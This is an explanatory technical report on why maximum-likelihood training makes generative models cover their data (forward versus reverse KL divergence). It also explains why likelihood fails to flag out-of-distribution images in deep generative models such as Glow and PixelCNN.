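# Why maximum likelihood covers its data, and why likelihood fails to detect outliers in deep generative models

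## What is a likelihood model, and how was it meant to find outliers?

A generative model is a statistical model of how some kind of data is distributed. Given many photographs, for instance, it represents which arrays of pixel values are common and which are rare, and it can usually produce new samples. A likelihood model is a generative model that can also score: it takes any input and returns a number for how probable that input is under the model. That number is the input's likelihood. (Statisticians reserve the word for a function of the model's parameters. People who work on deep generative models apply it, more loosely, to single inputs.)

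The standard way to fit such a model is maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the parameters to make the likelihood of the training data as high as possible. Likelihood also seemed useful for detecting outliers. If a high likelihood means that an input resembles the training data, a low one should mean that it is an outlier, and a system could decline to act on it. Researchers held some version of this expectation for decades, until experiments in 2018 showed that image models gave higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs of objects they had been trained on.

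### Density and probability

When data take discrete values, a model can give each possible input a probability, and the probabilities sum to 1. With continuous data, any single point typically has probability zero, so the model gives a density instead, which is probability per unit of volume. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) explicitly notes that only an integral of the density over a region yields a probability, so the density at a single input cannot be read as one.

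If a number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5, its density is 2 across that interval, because 2 × 0.5 = 1. The probability that it falls between 0.1 and 0.2 is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. A density above 1 is ordinary; Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, plots two densities for an input between 0 and 1 on a vertical axis that runs up to 3. Density also depends on units. Measuring the same data in units half as large doubles every value and lowers the density in the example from 2 to 1.

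Digital images are discrete, since each colour value is an integer from 0 to 255, but several kinds of model produce densities. A density model trained directly on integers can raise its likelihood without limit by placing ever narrower, taller spikes on them. The usual remedy, dequantization, is to add random noise, uniform between 0 and 1, to every value. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) shows that the average log-density on the noisy data is then a lower bound on the average log-probability of a discrete model that gives each image the total density inside its own unit cube. *Flow++* (2019) writes out the derivation, which needs only the fact that the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. Since no discrete model can give an image a probability above 1, spikes can no longer raise the average log-density without limit.

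### Log-likelihood, entropy and KL divergence

The likelihood of a whole image is tiny, so people work with its logarithm, which also turns the product of likelihoods over independent training examples into a sum. If p is the distribution that produced the data and q is the model, maximum likelihood means choosing the q with the highest average log-likelihood, E_p[log q(x)], where E_p is the average over inputs drawn from p.

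Entropy is the average negative log-probability of a distribution under itself:

H(p) = −E_p[log p(x)]

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Entropy can be negative for a density, though not for a discrete distribution. For example, a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.5 has a density of 2, so its entropy is −log₂ 2, or −1 bit.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model is from the data:

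KL(p || q) = E_p[log p(x) − log q(x)] = −E_p[log q(x)] − H(p)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The H(p) term on the right-hand side depends only on the data, so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising the average log-likelihood. In practice p is unknown, so the average is taken over the training examples.

The KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Suppose the data are tosses of a fair coin and the model assigns heads a probability of 0.9. The forward KL, KL(data || model), is about 0.74 bits, while the reverse KL, KL(model || data), is about 0.53 bits. Maximum likelihood minimises the forward KL.

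### Bits per dimension

Papers on image models mostly report likelihood in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of values in the input. A lower score means a higher likelihood. An image of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels has 3,072 values. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all 256 levels of every value scores exactly 8 bits per dimension, or 24,576 bits for the image. A score of 3.5 for the same image means 10,752 bits, which is 7,453 in natural-log units ("nats").

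*Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) interprets these numbers as the bits that a compression scheme built on the model would need for each colour value, not counting a small overhead.

A small difference in bits per dimension is an enormous difference in likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a reduced version of Glow, a well-known image model, and it reached 3.46 bits per dimension on a set of small photographs, compared with 3.35 for the full-size version. That gap of 0.11 is about 338 bits per image, so the likelihoods differ by a factor of roughly 10 to the power of 102 per image, in the geometric mean. A gap of one whole bit per dimension is a factor of about 10 to the power of 925.

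Log-density also depends on the scale of the pixel values. Some models rescale these values to lie between 0 and 1, as *Adversarial Symmetric Variational Autoencoder* (2017) does by dividing by 256. This raises log-density by 8 bits per dimension, so a negative log-likelihood of 3.5 bits per dimension becomes −4.5. The paper avoids this problem at test time by computing the probability of the whole interval that each pixel level occupies.

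### Four kinds of model that yield a likelihood

An autoregressive model puts the values of an input in a fixed order and predicts each one from those before it. For an image, the network takes in the preceding colour values and outputs a probability for each of the 256 levels the next value could have. By the chain rule of probability, the product of the conditional probabilities assigned to the actual values is the probability of the whole image, so the exact log-likelihood of a 32 × 32 colour image is a sum of 3,072 terms. PixelCNN, which appears in many of the outlier experiments, is an autoregressive model.

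A variational autoencoder (VAE) begins with a short vector of hidden variables, z, drawn from a simple distribution r(z), and a decoder network turns z into a distribution over images, q(x | z). The likelihood of an image is the average of q(x | z) over every z that might have produced it. For a neural decoder that integral is out of reach. A second network, the encoder, therefore proposes plausible values of z for a given image through a distribution e(z | x), and this gives a lower bound:

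log q(x) ≥ E_e[log q(x | z)] − KL(e(z | x) || r(z))

Training maximises the bound, and papers often report the bound in place of the likelihood. The bound can fall further below the likelihood for some inputs than for others. In *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016) proposed estimating the likelihood more carefully with annealed importance sampling, which moves in small steps from the simple distribution over z to the one that fits the image.

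A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that maps each input x to a point z = f(x) of the same dimension, where z should follow a simple noise distribution with density n, usually a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives an exact density:

log q(x) = log n(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x, and its determinant is the factor by which f expands or shrinks a tiny region around x. The second summand is the volume term. In the earlier example, f(x) = 2x maps the interval from 0 to 0.5 onto the interval from 0 to 1, where the noise is uniform with density 1. The map stretches everything by 2, so the density of x is 1 × 2 = 2. In Glow and its relatives, the network consists mainly of coupling layers, which leave half of the values unchanged and use them to compute a scaling and a shift for the other half. The logarithm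 of the determinant is then the sum of the log-scalings, plus a contribution from the layers that mix channels. If the coupling layers shift without scaling, the volume term is the same for every input.

In a diffusion model, noise is gradually added to the data until only noise is left, and a network is trained to reverse this. The model's likelihood can be estimated in two ways, and *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) uses both. The first is a variational lower bound, much as in a VAE. The second replaces the random denoising path with a deterministic one, given by the probability-flow equation, that has the same distribution at every noise level. To score an input, one follows it along this path to the noise end, takes the log-density there, and adds a continuous volume term for how much the flow expands or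 contracts space along the way. The result is exact except for errors in the numerical solver and in the estimate of that expansion.

Generative adversarial networks, for years the best-known image generators, don't provide such a score. Nalisnick and colleagues note that evaluating these networks' likelihood was still an open problem in 2018. The rest of this report covers them only briefly.

### Bishop's threshold

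The proposal to use these scores to detect outliers is older than any of the deep models. In 1994, Christopher Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* proposed fitting a density to a network's training inputs and distrusting the network wherever that density was low. Industry was reluctant to rely on neural networks because it was hard to show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, and inputs unlike the training data were an obvious source of error. Bishop tested the method on a system that monitored oil flow in pipelines.

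To detect outliers by likelihood, one fits a model q to the training inputs, chooses a threshold λ, and treats an input x as an outlier unless q(x) > λ. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) describes the common way to choose λ, which is to make the accepted region hold a fixed share of the probability, such as 95%. For a standard normal distribution, this gives a λ of about 0.058 and accepts everything between −1.96 and 1.96. For a deep model, one can compute q(x) for a few thousand held-out ordinary inputs and set λ to the fifth percentile of those values. By construction, the rule then wrongly flags about one ordinary input in twenty.

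A classifier needs this even though it already produces probabilities, because those probabilities are divided among the classes it knows. Bishop describes the standard safeguard, the reject option, in which the system refuses to answer if the probability of the most likely class falls below a cut-off. This catches inputs that lie between two known classes, but an input unlike any of the classes can still fall well inside the region assigned to one of them and get a confident label. Nalisnick and colleagues cite an experiment in which rotating a handwritten digit can cause this. A density over the inputs seems to fill this gap, because it can be low when an input fits none of the classes.

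Smyth reached the same idea in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, while working on the large antennas that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory uses to track spacecraft. A classifier could learn a handful of common faults, but thousands of others were possible, and a classifier has no built-in way of detecting data unlike its training set. Smyth added an "unknown" state and used a density model, a mixture of ten Gaussians, to help decide when the antenna was in it. During a test on a 34-metre antenna in California, the system assigned a couple of minutes of data to the unknown state. This looked like a false alarm until someone inspected the sensor record and found large disturbances of unknown origin. Without the density model, the classifier detected a problem at the same moment but labelled it as one of the faults it had learned.

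Smyth's paper also corrects the history a little. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) credits Bishop with first proposing generative models, with a one-sided threshold on log-likelihood, for this job. Smyth, though, cites work from 1977 and 1993 that had already put thresholds on input densities, and complains that the level of the threshold is hard to choose. His own method needed a guess about what unknown data look like, which he called basically ill-posed. (Bishop's rule rests on a guess of the same kind, since it is the best possible one when outliers are spread uniformly.)

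The method was attractive in practice partly because it needs only examples of normal operation, so nobody has to collect failures or even list them. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, fitted a Gaussian mixture to "normal" states and used it to find epileptic seizures in a medical recording. *Novelty detection for the identification of abnormalities* describes the same approach to detecting odd vibrations in jet engines. The density model can also work alongside an existing predictor without changing the predictor, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) still considers such models well suited to this.

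Researchers often compare detectors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of outliers caught against the share of ordinary inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The AUROC equals the probability that the detector ranks a random in-distribution input as more normal than a random out-of-distribution (OOD) one. Suppose three ordinary inputs have log-likelihoods of −10, −12 and −15, and two outliers have −11 and −20. The ordinary input scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. A perfect detector gets 1, random guessing gets 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector ranks more pairs wrongly than correctly. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so log-likelihood and bits per dimension (with the sign reversed) give the same result for images of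 the same size.

The early systems had trouble with high-dimensional inputs. Smyth had twelve input features but gave the density model only two, because generative models scaled poorly as the number of inputs grew. Deep generative models seemed to remove that limit. They could fit thousands of pixel values at once, their held-out likelihoods kept improving, and their samples looked more and more like photographs. By 2017, a panel at a workshop on approximate Bayesian inference was again suggesting that a system should refuse to predict when the input density is low.

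The optimism rested on an argument that people seldom spelled out. Total probability is fixed at 1, so when training raises the density around the training data, the density must be low over most of the remaining space, and a picture of something else should fall there. The argument doesn't establish which pictures fall there, but before 2018 this gap did not look serious. Nalisnick and colleagues report that they started by assuming a well-calibrated model would give its training data higher density than it gave some other data set.

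## Why does maximum likelihood make a model cover its data?

The maximum-likelihood objective evaluates a model only on the training examples, so the density of every other input depends on how the model generalizes from them. The objective penalizes a model heavily for leaving out part of the data, but only lightly for placing probability where there are no data.

### From likelihood to forward KL

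Minimising the forward KL is the same as maximising E_p[log q(x)], since the entropy of the data doesn't depend on the model. Training replaces this with an average over N independent examples x₁, …, x_N:

(1/N) Σ log q(xᵢ)

As N grows, this average approaches E_p[log q(x)]. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) gives the derivation as a single chain of equations, ending with the limit of infinitely many examples.

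Nobody has infinitely many examples, but there is a version for a finite training set. Let p̂ be the empirical distribution, which puts probability 1/N on each training example and none anywhere else. For discrete data, Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, shows that the relation is exact:

KL(p̂ || q) = −H(p̂) − (1/N) Σ log q(xᵢ)

For instance, if ten tosses of a coin give seven heads, the likelihood is q⁷(1 − q)³, where q is the model's probability of heads. This peaks at q = 0.7, which is also where KL(p̂ || q) reaches zero. For continuous data the identity holds only formally, since a finite set of points has no density and the entropy term is infinite. *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (Zhang, Bird and colleagues, 2019) writes that term as a constant, which is harmless because it doesn't depend on the model.

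So training on a finite set fits the model to p̂, while the goal is to fit p. The difference is negligible for a model with two parameters and thousands of examples, but not for a very flexible one.

### The price of leaving something out

For discrete data, the forward KL is a sum over all possible inputs:

KL(p || q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

If x has positive probability in the data and the model's probability for it shrinks towards zero, the ratio p(x)/q(x) grows without limit, and so does the divergence. If x never occurs in the data, p(x) = 0 and its term in the sum is zero, whatever q(x) is.

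Aboulalaâ concludes that the forward KL places "zero penalty" on probability outside the data. That is correct for the individual entry but misleading about the total. The model's probabilities sum to 1, so whatever it spends elsewhere is missing from the data. Suppose that a model places a share ε of its probability outside the data and distributes the rest over the data in the right proportions. Then q(x) = (1 − ε)p(x) for every real input, and

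KL(p || q) = −log(1 − ε)

With natural logarithms, wasting 1% of the probability costs 0.01 nats, wasting half costs 0.69 nats, and wasting 90% costs 2.3 nats. (For an image, whose negative log-likelihood runs to thousands of nats, even the last of these is tiny.)

Now suppose that 1% of the data form a separate cluster, and that the model gives this cluster a probability of δ when it should be 0.01. The rest of the data again get the right proportions. The cost is

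0.01 log(0.01/δ) + 0.99 log(0.99/(1 − δ))

The penalty for neglecting a cluster grows without limit as δ, the probability the model gives the cluster, approaches zero. But it grows only logarithmically, so a model can neglect a rare cluster quite severely before the loss becomes large. For a cluster holding 1% of the data, the penalty is about 0.08 nats when δ is one in a million and about 2.25 nats when δ is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The second penalty is about the same as that for wasting 90% of all the probability. Descriptions of the forward KL tend to emphasize the case δ = 0, where the penalty is infinite.

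This tendency is usually called mode covering, a mode being a peak of a distribution. The idea is older than deep generative models. In *Divergence measures and message passing*, Minka (2005) compared methods for approximating a complicated distribution with a simpler one, and described the forward KL as "inclusive", a term from earlier work by Frey and colleagues. An inclusive fit avoids false negatives, which are inputs that the data contain but the model rules out. The reverse KL is "exclusive" and avoids false positives. A figure in Bishop's 2006 textbook shows that a single Gaussian fitted to a two-peaked distribution spreads over both peaks under the forward KL, and sits on one peak or the other under the reverse KL. Teachers still use the figure, for example in lecture slides by Gutmann (2025).

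### Exchanging the arguments

The reverse KL weights each input by the model's probability:

KL(q || p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x) / p(x))

The costs now change places. Any probability that the model puts where the data have none makes the divergence infinite, while leaving out part of the data has a modest price. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CoDMD*, a paper on fast video generation, give an exact result for an idealised case. Let the data be a mixture of components that don't overlap, p = π₁p₁ + … + π_K p_K, where the weights π sum to 1. Suppose that the model must equal one of these components. Wherever component j has any probability, p is simply π_j p_j, so the ratio q/p equals 1/π_j everywhere it matters, and

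KL(p_j || p) = −log π_j

With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the three choices have reverse KLs of 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30 nats, so the best choice is the component with the largest weight. If the model only approximates component j, its misfit to that component is added to −log π_j. The paper's conclusion that reverse KL "never penalizes the absence of other modes" is too strong, because −log π_j is the penalty for omitting them. This penalty is finite, and it is small when the omitted part is small. If a model drops 1% of the data and gets the rest right, the penalty is −log 0.99, or 0.01 nats, which is also the forward KL penalty for wasting 1% of the probability.

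Minka had noticed the same effect in a wider family of divergences that includes both KLs. Towards the exclusive extreme of that family, the best Gaussian fits the peak with the most probability mass, even if another peak is taller.

The choice between forward and reverse KL often depends on whether one has samples from p or a formula for it. *Training Neural Samplers with Reverse Diffusive KL Divergence* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that someone with samples from p can estimate the forward KL, up to a constant, by averaging −log q over them. Someone with a formula for p but no samples, such as a physicist who knows the energy of every arrangement of some particles, can estimate the reverse KL using samples from the model, even if the formula lacks its normalising constant. A set of photographs provides samples but no formula, so maximum likelihood is the natural choice there,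 whether or not one wants the model to cover modes.

### One Gaussian, two peaks

A small example can be worked out completely. Let the data be an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1, centred at −3 and 3, and let the model be a single Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². Its average negative log-likelihood on the data is

½ log(2πσ²) + E_p[(x − μ)²] / (2σ²)

For any σ, this is smallest when μ equals the mean of the data. Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero shows that σ² should equal the variance of the data. (Zhang and colleagues give the same result for any p in their 2019 paper, and Minka generalises it: in an exponential family, the forward-KL fit has the same average as the data for each feature that defines the family.) The mean here is 0. The variance is 10, of which 1 comes from the width of each peak and 9 from the squared distance between each peak and the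 centre (3²).

The table compares this fit with a Gaussian placed exactly on the right-hand peak, which is very close to one of the two best fits under the reverse KL. A Gaussian placed exactly on the left-hand peak does equally well.

| | Data | Broad fit: mean 0, variance 10 | One-peak fit: mean 3, variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density at −3 | 0.199 | 0.080 | 0.000000006 |
| Density at 0 | 0.0044 | 0.126 | 0.0044 |
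| Density at 3 | 0.199 | 0.080 | 0.399 |
| KL(data \|\| model), nats | 0 | 0.46 | 8.31 |
| KL(model \|\| data), nats | 0 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The one-peak fit has such a high forward KL because it misses half the data. An example at −3 has a negative log-likelihood of 18.9 nats under the one-peak fit and 2.5 under the broad one. An example at 3 has 0.9 nats under the one-peak fit and 2.5 under the broad one. Maximum likelihood selects the broad fit because it lowers the negative log-likelihood by 16.4 nats on half the data and raises it by only 1.6 on the other half.

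The one-peak fit has a reverse KL just under log 2, or 0.693 nats. The result for disjoint mixtures gives log 2 for a component of weight one half, and the small difference comes from the slight overlap of the peaks. The broad fit has a higher reverse KL because about a quarter of its samples fall between −1 and 1, where only 2.3% of the data lie.

What matters for detecting outliers is the middle row. The data are at their thinnest between the peaks at 0, and the broad fit has its highest density there, 28 times the true value. Suppose that all the outliers sit at 0. The true density is higher at 99.7% of the data than at 0, so a detector based on it has an AUROC of 0.997. The fitted model's density is lower at every other point than at 0, and the AUROC is 0. Nothing went wrong in training, since this is the best Gaussian that maximum likelihood can find. (Whether anything similar happened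 to the image models is a separate question, for later.)

The example is more extreme with the narrower peaks that He and colleagues use, which are at −3 and 3 and each have a variance of 0.01. The forward-KL fit hardly changes, with a variance of 9.01. Its density at the centre is 0.13, but the true density there is now around 10⁻¹⁹⁵.

A forward-KL fit can also misplace probability in ways other than covering a gap between peaks. Minka gives an example with two binary variables, which could be two pixels that always match. Both are black in a quarter of the images and white in the rest. If the model has to treat the pixels as independent, the forward-KL fit makes each one black with probability 1/4, which is correct for each pixel separately. But it also produces mismatched pairs, which never occur in the data, with probability 6/16, and it makes white pairs nine times as common as black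 pairs instead of three times. The reverse-KL fit makes both pixels white every time. Minka declines to call either fit better, since the forward fit preserves the statistics of each pixel and the reverse fit preserves the impossibility of mismatched pairs.

### Where the contrast stops

In both examples the model was too simple for the data. If the family of models contains p itself, both divergences have the same optimum, because each is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. A mixture of two Gaussians fitted to the two-peaked data would recover both peaks and the gap between them, whichever divergence was minimized. Covering and seeking are therefore errors that appear at the optimum only when the family does not contain p. It is hard to say in general how far this helps with deep networks. They are far more flexible than a Gaussian, but no one can check that a given network family contains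 the distribution of natural photographs, and Aboulalaâ assumes that the corresponding condition fails for language models.

Even when the two objectives have the same optimum, training may also not reach it. Every training example contributes to the average log-likelihood, so an example that the model gives low probability keeps adding to the loss. The reverse KL is instead an average over the model's own samples. If none of them land near a distant peak in the data distribution, the estimate doesn't reflect that peak, and training can stop without covering it even when the network could represent all the peaks.

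Zhang and colleagues' 2019 experiments illustrate both points. They trained a neural network with the reverse KL on seven Gaussian clusters arranged in a circle, and it covered all seven. But they did this by adding noise to both the data and the model's outputs. The noise started wide, so that distant clusters had some influence on the fit early on, and narrowed tenfold during training. For handwritten digits, they trained with the forward KL for 20 epochs before switching to the reverse KL, to prevent the model from dropping modes.

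Adding Gaussian noise to a two-peaked distribution widens the peaks until they merge. In the example with peaks of variance 1 at −3 and 3, noise with a variance of 8 leaves a single hump that one Gaussian fits reasonably well. He and colleagues computed the reverse KL between a Gaussian and their narrow-peaked mixture at several noise levels. With little noise, the best fit covered only one peak, but with more noise it was centred between the peaks and wide enough to cover both. So even for a model with two parameters, whether reverse KL is mode seeking depends on the amount of noise.

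With a finite training set, training actually minimises KL(p̂ || q), and a model flexible enough to represent p̂ reaches the minimum by memorising the training examples. It then gives every new input a probability of zero, so its divergence from the true p can be infinite. (The spikes that a density model can place on integer pixel values are a related problem.) Mode covering therefore guarantees coverage of the training examples only. Coverage of unseen data has to come from something else, such as limited model capacity, early stopping, or the tendency of networks to give similar outputs for similar inputs. Aboulalaâ credits the forward KL with forcing a language model to fill in the gaps between its training texts. But the paper's explanation relies on the smoothness of the network, which a lookup table trained with the same objective would lack, so it would leave the gaps unfilled.

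### Tests with flexible models

Recent work on neural samplers, networks that learn to draw from a distribution given only its formula, suggests that the direction of the KL divergence still matters in practice. Although these networks are far more flexible than a single Gaussian, He and colleagues report that plain reverse-KL training typically leaves them with only a few modes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage*, instead used an objective analogous to the forward KL. Since they have no samples from p, they reuse earlier outputs of the sampler, add noise, and weight each one by an estimate of how much more probable it is under p than under the sampler. On two-dimensional mixtures with 40, 80 and 120 peaks, and on systems of up to 55 particles, this method beat the existing samplers they compared, including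 the one by He and colleagues. The gain is consistent with the direction mattering, but the methods also differ in how they estimate their gradients. The weighting also can't restore a peak that the noisy outputs never reach.

Another test case is distillation, in which a small or fast "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The student is usually less capable by design, so some misfit is guaranteed. Kim and Baek (2026), in *Explain in Your Own Words*, distil language models' reasoning and describe the choice between forward and reverse KL as a key trade-off. With P as the teacher's distribution over the next token (a word or piece of a word) and Q as the student's, they use a compromise between the two:

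β KL(P || M) + (1 − β) KL(Q || M), where M = βP + (1 − β)Q

As β approaches 0, this behaves like the forward KL, and as β approaches 1, like the reverse KL, apart from a scaling factor. The distilled students improved by up to 54.4% over the undistilled baseline on reasoning benchmarks. The method also selects which tokens to learn from, has the teacher rank the student's suggestions, and rewards the student for confident predictions, so the gain can't be attributed to the choice of divergence.

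*CoDMD* has a similar limitation. It compresses a 50-step video generator into a 4-step student with a reverse-KL objective, and attributes the student's weak motion and broken layouts to mode seeking. Adding a term that compares generated samples and frames with each other raised the overall score on VBench, a video benchmark, from 83.38 to 84.46 for the smaller model and from 83.81 to 84.87 for the larger, with a much bigger gain in the amount of motion. These gains are consistent with mode seeking being the cause, but comparison with a forward-KL student trained under the same conditions would test it more directly. The seven-cluster experiment is the closest to such a comparison, and the reverse KL lost nothing in it.

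### Does covering spoil the samples?

The broad Gaussian is a bad generator as well as a bad detector. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh describe the same problem in approximating a two-peaked distribution over a model's parameters, where matching the mean centres the approximation on implausible values. If image models do the same with photographs, some of their samples should be unrecognisable, and for years samples from likelihood-trained models did look worse than those from generative adversarial networks (GANs).

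Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, questioned whether maximum likelihood was the right objective for generating samples. In Li and Malik's summary of the case, a generator should be penalised severely for an implausible sample, as it is under the reverse KL but not the forward KL. Zhang and colleagues (2019) credit Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), a widely read introduction to GANs, with the suggestion that forward-KL training might explain poor images.

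Li and Malik (2018), in *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, replied that the argument for reverse KL assumes access to the true distribution. If the training set is used in its place, the reverse KL is finite only when the model gives zero probability to everything outside that set, which rules out generalisation. This is a sound objection to using the reverse KL naively, but it is weaker than it seems. An unlimited model also memorises the training set under the forward KL, and adding noise to both distributions, as in the seven-cluster experiment, makes the reverse KL finite.

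Their better argument is about measurement. They separate precision, the ability to generate plausible samples, from recall, the ability to generate every kind of input in the data. A model that may drop modes can improve its precision simply by giving up the difficult ones, so attractive samples no longer show that it has learned the distribution. If a model has to cover everything, better samples are real progress. Li and Malik go too far in saying that maximum likelihood always guarantees full recall. It guarantees a non-zero density at each training example, and the one-peak Gaussian has that too, with 0.000000006 at −3, yet in practice it never produces a sample there. (The conference NIPS rejected their paper in 2018, and they posted the reviews alongside it.)

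There is little experimental evidence that covering harms samples. On handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues' 2019 model produced sharper images after reverse-KL training than after further forward-KL training. But the two runs also used different amounts of added noise, 0.8 for the reverse KL and 0.2 for the forward KL, and sharpness doesn't measure whether some kinds of digit became rarer. The same paper also describes a more ordinary source of poor images, the Gaussian noise that a VAE's decoder commonly adds to every pixel. Many researchers quietly leave that noise out when they display samples.

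GANs aren't clear evidence either. Li and Malik note that one common form of GAN training minimises the reverse KL minus a bounded quantity, but only if the discriminator, the network trained to tell samples from data, is infinitely powerful. Other researchers had shown that a GAN can drop a vast number of modes without a discriminator of realistic size detecting it. Good-looking samples with missing modes could therefore come from the discriminator's limited size as easily as from the divergence.

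In language models, even a little misplaced probability can badly degrade a generator's output. Aboulalaâ supposes that implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step. The chance that a text of 500 tokens contains none of them is then 0.97⁵⁰⁰, or about one in four million, and each bad token influences everything generated after it. Aboulalaâ attributes this to mode covering, but part of the cause is the model's output layer, which gives every token a positive probability under any training objective. The usual remedy is nucleus sampling, applied after training, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to, say, 0.95, rescales those probabilities and draws only from that set. This lets developers train with the forward KL and still avoid most of the implausible samples. It doesn't help an outlier detector that scores inputs by the original q(x), which still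 includes any probability that training left in the gaps.

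## What happened when trained models scored unfamiliar images?

Nalisnick and colleagues (preprint 2018, ICLR 2019) trained a model on one set of images, then computed the likelihood it assigned to held-out images from that set and to images of the same size from a different set. For several pairs of data sets, the unfamiliar images received higher likelihoods.

### Photographs and house numbers

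The best-known pair is CIFAR-10 and SVHN. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, including dogs, horses, boats and trucks. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains pictures of digits from Google Street View. Images in both sets have 3,072 colour values, so their scores are directly comparable. The other main pair is FashionMNIST, which shows items of clothing, and MNIST, which shows handwritten digits. Both contain greyscale images with 784 values each.

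These sets are easy to tell apart, and not only for people. Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, reduced each CIFAR-10 and SVHN image to 30 numbers and trained a tiny network, with three hidden units, to decide which set it came from. The network was right for 95.6% of the CIFAR-10 images and 99.1% of the SVHN images. (It had labelled examples of both sets to learn from, though, which an outlier detector doesn't.)

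Nalisnick and colleagues worked mainly with their smaller version of Glow, which fit on one graphics processor and still produced good samples. The table gives its average scores and their equivalents in bits per image. Lower scores mean higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension | Bits per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 | 10,402 |
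| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 | 10,641 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test | 2.389 | 7,339 |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform grey | 0.589 | 1,809 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random values | 15.773 | 48,455 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, training | 2.902 | 2,275 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test | 2.958 | 2,319 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST, test | 1.833 | 1,437 |
| FashionMNIST | Uniform black | 0.339 | 266 |
| FashionMNIST | Random values | 8.686 | 6,810 |

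The CIFAR-10 model gives images of house numbers a log-likelihood about 3,300 bits higher, on average, than it gives test photographs. The geometric mean of their likelihoods is therefore higher by a factor of roughly 10 to the power of 994. A compression scheme built on this model would need 31% fewer bits for a house number than for a photograph of the kind it was designed for.

Overfitting can't account for a gap of this size. The model scores its training photographs only about 240 bits per image better than the held-out ones, but it scores SVHN images more than 3,000 bits better than the training photographs. Nalisnick and colleagues' histograms also rule out a few unusual images distorting the average, since the whole SVHN distribution is shifted towards higher likelihood.

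The scores look more sensible when two models are compared on the same images. A Glow trained on SVHN reaches 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN test images, about 1,000 fewer bits per image than the CIFAR-10 model. A Glow trained on MNIST reaches 1.262 on MNIST, against 1.833 for the FashionMNIST model. In both cases, the model trained on the matching dataset assigns the images higher likelihood. But an outlier detector has to compare different images under a single model, and the training objective doesn't include that comparison.

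### Further pairs, and a blank image

The inversion also appeared with other training sets. A Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, gave higher likelihood to SVHN than to CelebA. One trained on ImageNet, a large and varied set of photographs, gave higher likelihood to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes) than to ImageNet. The difference was very large for SVHN and modest for the two CIFAR sets. Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same behaviour in Real NVP, a predecessor of Glow.

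The inversion also occurs in models other than flows. When a PixelCNN and a VAE were trained separately on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, the histogram for the unfamiliar images was shifted towards higher likelihood in all four cases. The PixelCNN gives each image a probability rather than a density, so the inversion can't be just a side effect of working with densities.

However, the failure disappears when the data sets swap roles. A Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 lower likelihood than SVHN, and one trained on MNIST gives FashionMNIST lower likelihood than MNIST. A researcher who tested only in this direction would therefore have missed the problem.

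The uniform images in the table are the most extreme case. Two earlier papers, on enlarging images and on synthesising speech, had reported that generative models often give their highest likelihood to constant inputs. The CIFAR-10 model gives a plain grey square a log-likelihood about 8,800 bits higher than that of the average test photograph. A detector based on this likelihood would rate blank grey frames from a broken camera as more normal than real pictures.

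At the other extreme, random values score 15.773 bits per dimension, almost twice the 8 bits of a model that treats every possible image as equally likely. So training did push the density of noise far down, as the argument from fixed total probability suggests, though that argument doesn't extend to house numbers or grey squares.

### What the controls rule out

Nalisnick and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 model's log-likelihood into the log-density of the noise vector (the latent term) and the volume term, and plotted them separately. The latent term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as it should be for unfamiliar images. But the volume term was clearly higher for SVHN, by enough to make SVHN's total log-likelihood higher too.

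That made the volume term an obvious possible cause. There was also a theoretical reason to suspect it, since it rewards a network for being sensitive to small changes in its input, which machine learning methods have long penalised. In a constant-volume Glow trained to test this, the coupling layers only shift values, so the volume term is the same for every image. SVHN still had higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 training set.

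A volume term that varies between images is therefore not necessary for the inversion. PixelCNN, which has no volume term, also shows it. The volume term may still contribute to the gap in the ordinary Glow, where it accounts for the whole gap in the plots. Glow's published code also restricts the scaling so that coupling layers can only shrink volume, but Nalisnick and colleagues report that the inversion persists under this restriction.

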